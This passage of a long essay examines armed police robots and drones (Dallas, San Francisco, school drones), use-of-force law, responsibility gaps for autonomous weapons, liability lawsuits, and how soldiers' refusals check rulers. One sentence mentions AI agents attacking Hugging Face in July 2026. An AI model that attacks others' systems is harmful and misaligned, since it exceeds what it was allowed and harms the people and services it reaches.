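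A police force could learn more by running new software for a year without showing officers its output. Independent reviewers would then check a random sample of the cases in which the software and the officers disagreed. This trial would cost more than a vendor's demonstration and would not show how officers' behaviour changes once they see the output, but it would count errors by both the software and the officers before the force gave the software any authority.

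## Armed police machines and the law on force

Unlike the policing software described so far, a few police machines can injure people directly, because they carry explosives, pepper gel, nets or stun weapons. People still decide when to use almost all of these machines, so real cases of their use are better evidence about armed robots than about autonomous ones.

### Dallas and San Francisco

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on police after a protest march in Dallas, Texas. He killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). Police cornered him in a community college around midnight and negotiated until about 2:30 a.m. EBSCO's *Shooting of Police Officers, Dallas (2016)* recounts that he claimed to have planted explosives in the building, but that nobody found any. The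 police chief, David Brown, said that Johnson also asked how many officers he had hit and talked about killing more.

Brown asked his team for a plan, and by his account they improvised one in 15 or 20 minutes. They attached a pound of C-4 to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it by remote control to within a few feet of Johnson and detonated the explosive, killing him. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* found nothing in the force's 12 pages of training papers to suggest that police had ever considered arming the robot.

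No US police department had killed anyone this way before. Brown said he made the decision himself because negotiations had failed, according to KFYO's *Grand Jury Clears Dallas Police in 2016 Sniper Shooting*. KERA News (2018) quotes him as saying it "wasn't an ethical dilemma" for him.

The robot changed Brown's options, although it made no decisions itself. Without it, he would have had to keep waiting or send officers towards a man with a rifle. The robot let him kill Johnson at little risk to his officers, but with a weapon that could not capture him.

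On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with remotely operated robots when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would do. The police said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns but might use explosives. Only a few senior officers could have authorised lethal use. Many residents objected even though a person would have controlled every robot. After public protests, the board reversed itself on 6 December and barred lethal use while a committee reconsidered the policy.

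### School drones and robot dogs

Campus Guardian Angel, a system from a Texas company, puts drones in American schools to confront gunmen before police arrive. In autumn 2026, Deltona High School in Florida became the first school to use it, according to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026). When someone raises the alarm, pilots in Austin fly the nearest drones towards the attacker, aiming to arrive within 15 seconds. The drones have sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and can ram a person at up to 60 miles an hour. They weigh about two pounds, so a drone flying at that speed would hit with nearly three times the energy of a 90-mile-an-hour baseball.

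A human team in Austin, not the police, decides whether to use force. It includes pilots, someone who tracks the attacker and a tactical commander, usually a veteran of hostage rescues, according to Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*. If a suspect is only carrying a gun, the operators use a two-way radio to try to talk him into putting it down. If he is shooting people, they go straight to ramming or pepper gel, a company director told Geo News (*Drones to fight school shooters?*, 2026). The chief executive, Justin Marston, says the company will ask local police for permission to use force but won't wait for it in an emergency. Nobody has yet used the drones in a real shooting.

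In June 2022, Axon, which makes Tasers, proposed putting drones armed with stun weapons in schools. It paused the plan within days, as most of its ethics board resigned in protest.

A Chinese robot dog may be the machine that comes closest to using force on its own. Tay (2026), in *How to catch a baddie*, reported from a police technology fair in Jiangsu province that the dog fires a net at anyone who raises a knife in front of it. Its maker, Nexwise, has trained it to respond "on its own" to more than 200 situations and has sold it to 30 cities. If that description is accurate, engineers decided to use force when they chose which movements would trigger the net. But a demonstration at a sales fair is weak evidence of how police use the dog, and an officer on the street may have to approve each shot.

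Engineers at the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, have proposed a much more ambitious system in which machines put down a riot. Il Giornale's *Zero contatto fisico* relays a South China Morning Post report on their published study. Drones, driverless armoured vehicles and robot dogs with nets and tasers would seal off the area and arrest agitators identified beforehand. Human supervisors would stay elsewhere and set ethical limits instead of giving tactical orders. The machines would still have to tell a violent agitator from a panicking bystander in a dense crowd.

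China's working machines have less authority. Traffic robots in Hangzhou carry no guns and have no power of arrest, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). The state arms company NORINCO is testing a humanoid robot, Fuxi, that can push people back with a shield. An operator can control it remotely, and nothing shown in public suggests that it decides by itself whether to use force, according to Finance.ua's *Гуманоидные роботы для противодействия массовым беспорядкам*.

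Automatic force doesn't require AI. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, described a much simpler device in a 2014 report to the General Assembly. The German system releases tear gas if an intruder ignores a warning and goes further into a restricted area.

### When the law allows force

Courts ruled on weapons that fire without a human operator long before police had robots. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's Supreme Court upheld damages for a trespasser shot by a shotgun trap in an empty farmhouse. The owners could not lawfully have shot him for trespassing if they had been there, so they could not set a device to do it. By the same reasoning, police should not be allowed to use a machine to apply force that an officer in its place could not lawfully use.

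The strictest widely recognised test for officers' use of force comes from the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials (1990). Officers may use firearms in a few situations, mainly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when milder means are not enough. They may kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The principles are not a treaty, but Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) uses them to interpret the right to life, which treaties protect. Under that interpretation, force must be necessary and proportionate to the threat, and lethal force must also be a last resort.

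American constitutional law gives police more latitude. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis officer had shot an unarmed 15-year-old climbing a fence to escape after a burglary. The Supreme Court held that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. *Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general test for police use of force. An officer had become suspicious when Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, hurried in and out of a shop while looking for orange juice to treat an insulin reaction. Police ignored his explanation, handcuffed him and injured him. The Court said judges should ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, without the benefit of hindsight, and allow for split-second decisions. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), it added that they must consider the whole encounter, including what led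 up to the moment of danger.

An American officer can therefore lawfully shoot someone holding a phone if a reasonable officer would have mistaken it for a gun and feared for someone's life. In Dallas, a reasonable officer could well have considered Johnson an immediate threat. It is less clear that killing him was strictly unavoidable, since police had already contained him for more than two hours.

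The allowance for split-second decisions suits machines poorly. The Court made it because officers are frightened and have little time to think, but a robot isn't frightened, and its engineers may have chosen its response months earlier. It would be odd to excuse a mistake in that choice as a decision made under pressure.

### A man who doesn't drop what he is holding

Suppose a patrol robot with a stun weapon finds a man in a badly lit car park. He has something dark in his hand, and a couple are loading their car ten metres from him. The robot tells him to drop the object, and he doesn't.

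The robot must first identify the object, and the false gun alert in Baltimore County showed how a high confidence score can mislead. Even a correct identification would reveal little about whether the person is a threat, since a man can carry a real knife home from work.

It then has to judge his intent. He may be deaf or drunk, speak another language, or be ill, as Graham was. He may not believe that a robot can give him orders. Human Rights Watch points out that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine, which could mistake their fear for a threat. An officer in doubt can ask what is wrong and learn from the answer. A robot with a language model could ask too, but it would still have to judge whether to believe his answer.

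The robot can measure distance and speed better than an officer can, which helps it judge whether an attack is imminent. The man could reach the couple in about seven seconds at a walk or two at a run. If he has a gun, he could attack without moving. The time available therefore depends on whether the object is a gun, which the robot has not reliably determined, and on what he is about to do, which no sensor can measure.

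The robot must also consider alternatives. It could switch on a floodlight, warn the couple, move between them and the man, or call an officer. If it uses the stun weapon, it should first check what the man might fall onto. Heyns, for example, said that police should not use tasers on people standing on walls.

The man begins to bend down. He may be putting the object on the ground, as ordered, or crouching to shoot. Raising his hands while still holding the object could look like taking aim. The robot must recognise a surrender before the movement is complete and be able to stop any action it has already started. *Photos* (Hartman, 2026) documents a Texas drill for the school drones in which a mock gunman surrendered to a drone, but a person was flying it.

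An early mistake can affect all these judgements. If the software mistakes a telephone for a gun, bending down looks like an attack. The crew of the Vincennes similarly mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter.

Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) argues that no design can solve this. A machine with fixed instructions can't keep reassessing a changing situation, while one that adapts to subtle cues becomes unpredictable and humans lose control of it. The dilemma is real, but the paper probably overstates it. Officers adapt too, and nobody can fully predict them. A police force could also run a robot through thousands of staged encounters, which it can't do with each recruit. But the tests would include only situations that somebody had thought of, and many situations on patrol would not be among them.

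### Whether a person must make the decision

Heyns also objected that killing by machine violates human dignity. Better technology might resolve doubts about a machine's judgement, but it could not answer this objection. Human Rights Watch develops the argument and says it would hold even if the machine made no errors. On this view, respect for a life depends on how someone decides to take it. The decision should come from a person who understands what death means and has to live with having caused it. An autonomous weapon matches its target to a pattern that developers chose before they knew anything about that individual.

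Heyns extended the objection to non-lethal force, writing that using unmanned systems against striking miners, even with less-lethal weapons, could easily seem like treating them as less than human. That would count against remotely controlled robots as well as autonomous ones, so he was partly troubled by the use of force from a distance.

Insisting on human officers for the sake of dignity could lead to more wrongful deaths. If officers wrongly killed ten of every million people they confronted, and machines would wrongly kill five, then keeping officers would mean five more deaths per million. The families of those five could reasonably ask whose dignity had been protected. Someone might still accept those deaths, just as societies forbid torture even where it might save lives. But nobody has shown that machines would make fewer mistakes, so for now the choice is hypothetical.

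Humans also do not always deliberate before using force. An officer who panics and fires after half a second has hardly weighed the value of a life. The dignity argument is more convincing when there is time to deliberate, as there was in Dallas, and police then have the least need to delegate the decision.

### Nothing to lose by waiting

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known case for armed autonomous robots in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He was writing about war. He argued that soldiers commit abuses partly out of fear, anger and the need to protect themselves, and that a robot could hold its fire even if that meant being destroyed. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the rules. He did not claim that such robots were ready, and he later supported a moratorium on them until they were proven to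 work.

The argument seems to suit policing even better, because police often shoot people they believe are about to shoot them. A robot could wait for the man in the car park to finish bending down, since the city might lose only a robot if he had a gun. A robot could also reach victims sooner, because it has no life to protect. In Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, police took 77 minutes to confront and kill a gunman who had murdered 21 people in a school, and fear would not have delayed a machine.

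The earlier rule compared the harm averted by acting at once with the harm of a false action. If only a $100,000 robot is at risk and a death is valued at $10 million, losing the robot counts as 0.01 deaths. Suppose acting at once raises the chance of saving the robot by 50 percentage points, and a reviewer would stop half of all mistaken killings. Delegation would then reduce expected harm only if the machine estimated the probability of a real threat at more than 99%. Most legal systems would not let police kill to protect a robot, so there is no reason to give a machine guarding only itself the authority to kill.

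If the man threatens the couple, waiting puts their lives at risk, and the robot loses the advantage that Arkin described. Supporters of delegation would then have to argue that the robot is faster or more accurate. A remotely piloted robot also has no life of its own to protect, and its pilot can wait just as long. Arkin's point is therefore a good reason to send a machine in place of an officer, but a much weaker reason to let the machine decide. Autonomy would help mainly when the radio link failed or the pilot was too slow, and a police force could program the robot to hold its fire in those cases.

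Removing the danger to officers doesn't guarantee restraint. The Dallas robot had no life of its own to protect, yet police used it to kill a suspect and end a standoff. Human Rights Watch accepts that machines would not act out of fear or anger, but argues that they would also lack the ordinary human reluctance to kill. A designer could program a machine to be cautious instead, but a police chief who wanted quicker results could ask for less caution.

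### Why soldiers may shoot when police may not

In war, soldiers may kill enemy fighters because they are enemy fighters, even when those fighters are asleep or retreating, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Soldiers must limit harm to nearby civilians, but they generally don't have to show that a particular enemy was about to hurt anyone. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* contrasts this "categorical killing" with the duty under human rights law to "individuate" force, which means justifying it against a specific person in the specific circumstances. Heyns traced the difference to the state's relationship with the people concerned. Police have to protect the public, which includes suspects, so they must consider a suspect's intentions and capture him if they can.

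A machine that could reliably recognise uniforms might do part of a soldier's job, but it would be little help to police, because what someone wears never makes it lawful for an officer to kill them. The difference is smaller in wars where fighters dress as civilians, because soldiers must then judge behaviour too.

Shooting at a missile avoids most of these difficulties. A missile has no dignity to violate and cannot surrender, and the defender doesn't need to attempt an arrest. Police, as Amnesty International notes, use weapons almost exclusively on people, so nearly any automatic police weapon would face both objections. The objections also apply to missile defence when the target has been misidentified. The passengers on Iran Air 655 and the crew of the British Tornado had intentions that mattered and lives that deserved consideration, but the people and software that classified their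 aircraft mistook the airliner for a fighter and the Tornado for a missile.

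## Who answers when the machine is wrong

When a police officer shoots the wrong man, the man's family can name someone to sue or see in court. If a machine makes the same mistake by itself, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. A more ordinary legal obstacle is that the law already protects many of the people a family might sue, whether or not a machine was involved.

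### The argument for a gap

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the usual rule for machines. A manufacturer specifies what its machine will do, and operators accept responsibility by using it as instructed. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The rule is fair because people should answer only for what they could control and foresee.

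Machines that keep learning after their sale don't fit the rule for assigning responsibility. Matthias imagined a lift that learns traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift's owner didn't order it to do this. The manufacturer wrote a sound program, but the lift has since changed its own settings, and a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors. Matthias did not expect society to give up such machines, so he expected the responsibility gap to widen.

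Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument that nobody could justly stand trial for this has four premises:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
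2. When a machine really chooses its own targets, its programmers and the commander who sent it lack that control or foresight.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either, because punishment has to make the offender suffer, and destroying a robot or docking its pay would not.
4. It is wrong to use a weapon if its nature typically leaves nobody who can justly answer for the people it kills.

Sparrow compared these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to be guilty themselves. He based his last premise on respect for the enemy, writing that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats its enemies like vermin.

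### What a commander can foresee

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that nobody has enough control or foresight. A commander who switches a battery to automatic mode can know that it will misidentify some aircraft, even without knowing which ones. Artillery officers don't know where every shell will land either, and they still answer for firing. Sparrow accepted this comparison for the weapons of his day, which would include Patriot and Phalanx. He thought it would fail as machines became more autonomous, because the commander would then be punished for the machine's choice.

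Who answers for a machine's mistake depends on what the commander has to foresee. If tests show that a program misidentifies one airliner in 10,000, whoever deploys it has foreseen that kind of accident, even if they don't know when it will happen. Porter argues in a doctoral thesis that delegation is the best way to think about unforeseen harms, and traces responsibility for them to the people who decided to delegate. They do seem responsible for taking the risk. It is harder to accept that they are responsible when a machine does something of a kind nobody had seen before, but they can use that excuse only the first time it happens. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, no developer could call such an attack unforeseeable.

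Some accidents will happen even when everyone has taken proper care. Matthias mentioned a Mars rover that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, where nobody is at fault and society bears the loss. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks people must still answer for such accidents. In his example, a lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The parents may demand an account of what happened, and it would be callous of the driver to say that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability" and applies it to anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against. For a self-driving lorry, that could include engineers, testers, regulators and users, and he concludes that AI makes too many people responsible rather than none.

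Kiener is persuasive about who owes an explanation, but he defines responsibility as owing an answer instead of deserving blame. Sparrow could accept Kiener's whole argument and still say that nobody deserves blame. Having many responsible people can also leave a victim's family no better off than having none, if each person refers the family to someone else.

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, because holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new machines. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) examines how much of this debate repeats older disputes about responsibility. Much of it probably does, since large organisations were hiding who made decisions long before they had computers.

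The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but doubts that they matter much. His position is easier to accept if machines kill fewer people than soldiers would. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome, because a machine could relieve people of choices that are terrible whichever way they go. An officer with one interceptor left and two cities under attack might be grateful for this relief, but the people in the undefended city would have no one who owed them an explanation. Police also need such relief much less, since most arrests can wait.

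### Four things a family may be missing

After a wrongful death, relatives may want an admission of moral blame, a criminal conviction, money or an explanation, and they can get some of these without the others. In its International Court of Justice filing on Iran Air 655, the United States said it had immediately announced that it intended to compensate the families while it investigated. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, about $250,000 each, without admitting liability. The families got money and a published investigation, but nobody faced trial or discipline. After the Gettysburg accident, the captain took the blame, but the Navy's public explanation was incomplete.

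Moral blame, criminal conviction, compensation and explanation have different requirements. Moral blame requires a fault, such as carelessness. A criminal conviction also requires proof of the state of mind that the crime involves, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge, which are rarely present when a machine malfunctions. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might still make individuals liable for what an autonomous weapon does. Compensation needs only a rule about who pays, and an explanation needs records and someone with a duty to disclose them.

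The philosophical argument therefore applies mainly to blame and guilt. Even if it is entirely correct, a government could still compensate every victim and publish every investigation, and the machine's autonomy would not excuse a failure to do so.

### Blaming the nearest person

Sometimes the blame falls on the wrong person, or on only one of the many people responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares a human operator who has little control over an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator can take the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

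In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving. The company quickly settled with her family, and prosecutors decided it was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

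Vasquez was partly to blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But the supervision experiments described earlier show that such lapses are predictable, and Uber chose to rely on one person watching. She was the only person convicted, although the failure had several causes.

An officer with 30 seconds to approve an interceptor could also contribute little to the decision but be easy to identify afterwards. Sparrow raised a version of this problem when he asked whether a fighter pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile is responsible if the computer was wrong.

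### Tracking and tracing

A person may be in the loop without having meaningful human control, which is the ability to understand, direct and answer for what a system does. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

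The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado failed at tracking, because its criteria were too broad to reflect its commanders' wish to spare allied pilots. It probably failed at tracing too, since the crew didn't know how often its classifications were wrong. Michigan's MiDAS system also failed at tracking, because officials wanted to find dishonest claimants but the program responded to mismatched forms.

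Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a captain who understands a Phalanx well could meet both. The conditions are less useful as a legal test, because they don't specify how much a person must understand or how closely a machine must follow human reasons. They also leave open whose reasons count, and software could perfectly track the wishes of a police chief who wants more arrests.

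### Why the Iran Air families lost in court

Relatives of some of the people aboard Iran Air 655 sued the United States for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defective design. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) without deciding whether anyone had been careless.

People can sue the US government only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims but excludes those that arise from the military's "combatant activities" in "time of war". The judges held that significant armed conflict counts as war even if Congress has not declared it, and that the naval fighting in the Gulf qualified. They said the exclusion applied whether or not the crew had acted carefully, and whether its missiles were "smart" or dumb.

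The judges gave three reasons for this immunity. Congress did not want crews to hold back in battle for fear of a lawsuit. War also creates so many innocent victims that it would make little sense to compensate only those hurt by negligence. And few Americans would want to punish their own forces for trying to protect themselves. The worry about hesitation hardly applies to software, which does not fear lawsuits. Its engineers work years before the battle, when more caution would do no harm, and the prospect of paying damages might make them more careful.

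Private companies do not share the government's immunity, but the Ninth Circuit protected the makers of Aegis. It reasoned that nobody owes a duty of care to people against whom a military directs force in combat, and that holding the manufacturers liable would create a duty Congress had ruled out.

Military contractors now have less protection from negligence claims. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, let a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan pursue his claim against the company that had employed the bomber. The justices ruled by six votes to three that working in a war zone does not shield a contractor that disobeys the military's instructions. The contractor is protected only if the government ordered or authorised the conduct in question.

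The opinion also restated a three-part test for defective equipment from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A supplier is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government of the equipment's dangers. In *Boyle*'s example, if the government specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity, the manufacturer remains liable for leaving out a safety feature.

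### An interceptor hits an airliner

Suppose an air defence battery near Washington is in automatic mode in peacetime. Its software mistakes an airliner arriving from London for a cruise missile and fires, killing 200 people. One of the victims' families looks for somebody to sue.

The family would first sue the government. The immunity for combat probably doesn't apply, because the court in *Koohi* defined a time of war as one of organised and significant hostilities with another country's forces. The government would instead rely on the exclusion for decisions that involve policy judgement, which could cover the choice to buy the software and perhaps the choice to leave it in automatic mode. To overcome that exclusion, the family would have to show that somebody broke a fixed rule, such as an order to check civilian flight plans first.

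If the same accident happened during a real attack, the combat exclusion would almost certainly end the case. The family's one new argument would be that *Koohi* applied the immunity where "the person giving the order or firing the weapon" has a military purpose, and here no person fired. A court would probably reply that the officer who switched on automatic mode gave the order.

The family can't recover damages from that officer, because federal law makes the government the defendant in place of employees who are negligent at work. A court-martial could convict the officer of neglecting a duty, but not if the officer followed approved procedures.

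A suit against the software company is more promising than it was before *Hencely*. The Army may have specified how fast the software must be and how many errors it may make, but nobody specified the rule that the model learned from its training data. The family could argue that this makes the software more like the air conditioner. The company would answer that the Army tested the model, accepted its error rate and chose to use it, so the firing was the military's own act. No court is known to have decided such a case. The government might also end the suit early by claiming that the evidence is a state secret.

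The family's remaining option is to claim against the airline. Under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights, an airline must pay up to roughly $200,000 in proven damages for a passenger's death even if it did nothing wrong. It can avoid paying more by showing that it was not negligent. The family's first compensation would therefore come from the airline, the only organisation involved that had no part in the mistake.

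### Software orders an arrest

Suppose an American city lets its camera system send officers to arrest anyone whose face matches that of a suspect in a serious crime. American police can arrest such suspects in public without a warrant. Officers arrest a man and hold him overnight before his fingerprints show that he is somebody else. He sues under Section 1983, a civil rights law that allows claims against officials who violate the Constitution.

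The officer who arrested him would probably have qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier court decisions had clearly established that what they did was illegal. Courts have said little about arrests ordered by software, so the officer could argue that no such decision existed. The officer would also compare the computer's order to a bulletin from colleagues, which police may generally rely on.

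Suing a city is usually harder than suing an officer. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city isn't liable merely because it employs someone who broke the law. The victim must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Delegation would make this easier for this man to show, because the city's policy was to arrest people on a match. Cities also can't claim qualified immunity.

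He must still prove that the arrest was unconstitutional, and he could lose even if everyone agrees that the computer was wrong. Arresting an innocent person is often constitutional, because police need only probable cause, which means reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. If nine out of ten of the system's matches are right, a judge might well find that the police had probable cause. If only 47% are right, as in the earlier example of a crowd, the outcome would be uncertain, because the Supreme Court has declined to define probable cause as a percentage.

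A state agency would be even better protected, because Section 1983 does not allow damages claims against states. The people MiDAS accused had to rely on Michigan's constitution.

The man could also sue the company that made the software. For a civil rights claim, he would have to show that the company was exercising the state's authority. A claim that the software was a defective product would be uncertain because courts disagree about whether software is a product. The company's contract may describe matches as leads for investigators, but that description would be hard to take seriously if the company designed the system to send patrol cars.

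A person suing over a defective system needs its error rates, test results and perhaps its code, which companies often call trade secrets. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consider a computerised risk score although the company would not reveal how it weighed each factor. But in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to hand over details of a facial recognition search. Both were criminal cases, where a defendant's liberty is at stake. In a civil case, a judge can order the company to show this material to the lawyers and forbid them to publish it, so secrecy often makes a claim slower and more expensive without defeating it.

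### Making someone pay

Strict liability would solve much of the compensation problem. Whoever deploys the machine would compensate the people it wrongly harms, and those people would not have to prove fault. If a city's software wrongly arrested 20 people a year and each received $30,000, the city would owe $600,000, which it could weigh against what the software saves. The law should treat supervised systems the same way, or agencies could escape liability by adding an approval button that nobody has time to use.

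Paying damages changes behaviour only if it hurts whoever makes the decision. Court awards against the US government usually come from a central Treasury fund rather than the budget of the agency at fault. Joanna Schwartz, an American law professor, found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that officers had personally paid 0.02% of the money that victims won in civil rights cases against police. Their employers covered nearly all the rest. A rich city might accept the payments as the price of making more arrests.

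Rebecca Crootof, another American law professor, proposed a version for armed conflict in *War Torts* (2016). A state would pay for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, even if nobody had the intent required for a war crime. This would cover Sparrow's bombed prisoners, but it might not cover passengers on a misidentified airliner, because the law of war tolerates some honest mistakes and a state would owe nothing for a lawful one. States would also have to agree to the scheme, and those with the most autonomous weapons would have the most to lose.

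Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, states have already agreed to pay for damage that their space objects do on the ground or to aircraft in flight, whether or not they were careless. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978. The rule would seem to cover a Golden Dome interceptor that came down from orbit and hit a foreign airliner, but not a Patriot missile that hit the same aircraft. Only governments can claim, and the convention excludes harm to the launching state's own citizens.

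### Logs and a named commander

Mandatory logs would help explain errors. They should record the sensor readings, the software version, the mode it was in, and who chose that mode. The data tapes from the Vincennes showed that the airliner was climbing, although the crew remembered it descending, and a police log could show whether anyone looked at a photograph before an arrest. A log can't fully explain a neural network's decision because, as Matthias pointed out, nobody can read what such a network has learned by inspecting it. Investigators could still replay the recorded data through the same version to see whether it repeats the mistake. An outside body should hold a copy of the logs, since the force under investigation would otherwise control the evidence.

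Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must answer for every action in a war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. This weakens Sparrow's objection that punishing the commander would be unfair, because the commander would have volunteered. Accepting responsibility could reasonably oblige a commander to explain a disaster, face discipline or resign. It would not make the commander guilty of a crime, so a prison sentence would still require a fault of the commander's own.

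The commander also needs to know what the signature covers. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, borrows an idea from medicine, where patients can record what treatment they want in case they later cannot decide. People with authority over a weapon would study its behaviour in simulations slowed to human speed, then record in advance what it may do. If they did this properly, at least one person would have the understanding that tracing requires.

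The person who signs to accept responsibility for an autonomous system should have the power to keep it switched off. A lieutenant who signs for a missile battery can't delay its purchase, order more tests or refuse to connect it to the network, and would take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. For a national shield, the signatory should probably be the defence secretary or the general in charge of the programme. In a city it would be the police chief, whom elected officials can question in public and dismiss.

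## What is lost when soldiers and police cannot refuse

Whoever is formally in charge of an automated police force also controls what it does. A police chief with 1,000 officers needs most of them to agree to carry out his orders, but he would not need the agreement of 1,000 obedient robots.

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in the sixteenth century that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and borrows all the others from the people he rules. In 1973 the American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on the same idea, that a ruler falls when enough soldiers, police and clerks stop cooperating. Obedient machines would let a ruler do without the soldiers and police, though he would still need engineers to keep the machines running.

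Soldiers and police who refuse orders rarely mutiny openly. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) counts as defectors both officers who desert and those who just stand around.

### Leipzig, Moscow and Seoul

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting to break up the march, although some militiamen had failed to report for duty. The acting local party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Berlin for instructions, and Egon Krenz, a senior party leader, promised to call back. When he didn't, Hackenberg told the police to hold back, and the march passed peacefully. Historians disagree about whether anyone had given an order to shoot, and the size of the crowd probably influenced Hackenberg as much as conscience did.

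In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a large crowd outside. The KGB planned to storm the building with its Alpha commandos, but the assault never came and the coup collapsed on 21 August. After Yeltsin had won, Alpha's officers said that they had refused, but by then they had good reason to remember their hesitation as a refusal.

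The evidence from South Korea is better because officers testified about it under oath within months. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent special forces to the National Assembly. A colonel who controlled the restricted airspace over Seoul held up their helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. Another colonel testified that he had received an order to drag lawmakers out and had told reinforcements to wait at a bridge. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers. At about 1 a.m., little more than an hour after the first helicopters landed, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited that vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

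Software that cleared military flights automatically would have let the helicopters through at once. The colonel's query was routine, and an efficiency review could easily have recommended automating it.

### What the data on defection can prove

Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works* tests whether such refusals usually matter, using data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to change a regime, end an occupation or secede. It counts a defection only when a regime's forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Defections occurred in 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones.

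Those percentages cannot show that defections helped, because they leave out the campaigns that failed. Stephan and Chenoweth compared successes with failures among campaigns that regimes had met with violence, allowing for factors such as foreign support and how democratic the country was. Defections multiplied the odds of full success, rather than failure, by about 4.4. If those were the only two outcomes, defections would raise a campaign's chance of winning from 25% to about 60%.

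Defections are strongly associated with a campaign's success, but they may partly result from it. Soldiers have a strong reason to change sides when they can see that a government is about to fall. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarises research by Christoph Dworschak in which forces' views of who is likely to win affect whether they join an uprising. A very large crowd could also both bring down a government and persuade its police to stay in their barracks. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign only in its peak year, which hides the order of events, and they describe their causal claims as tentative. Their data also leave out campaigns that a government crushed at the start, possibly because its forces obeyed.

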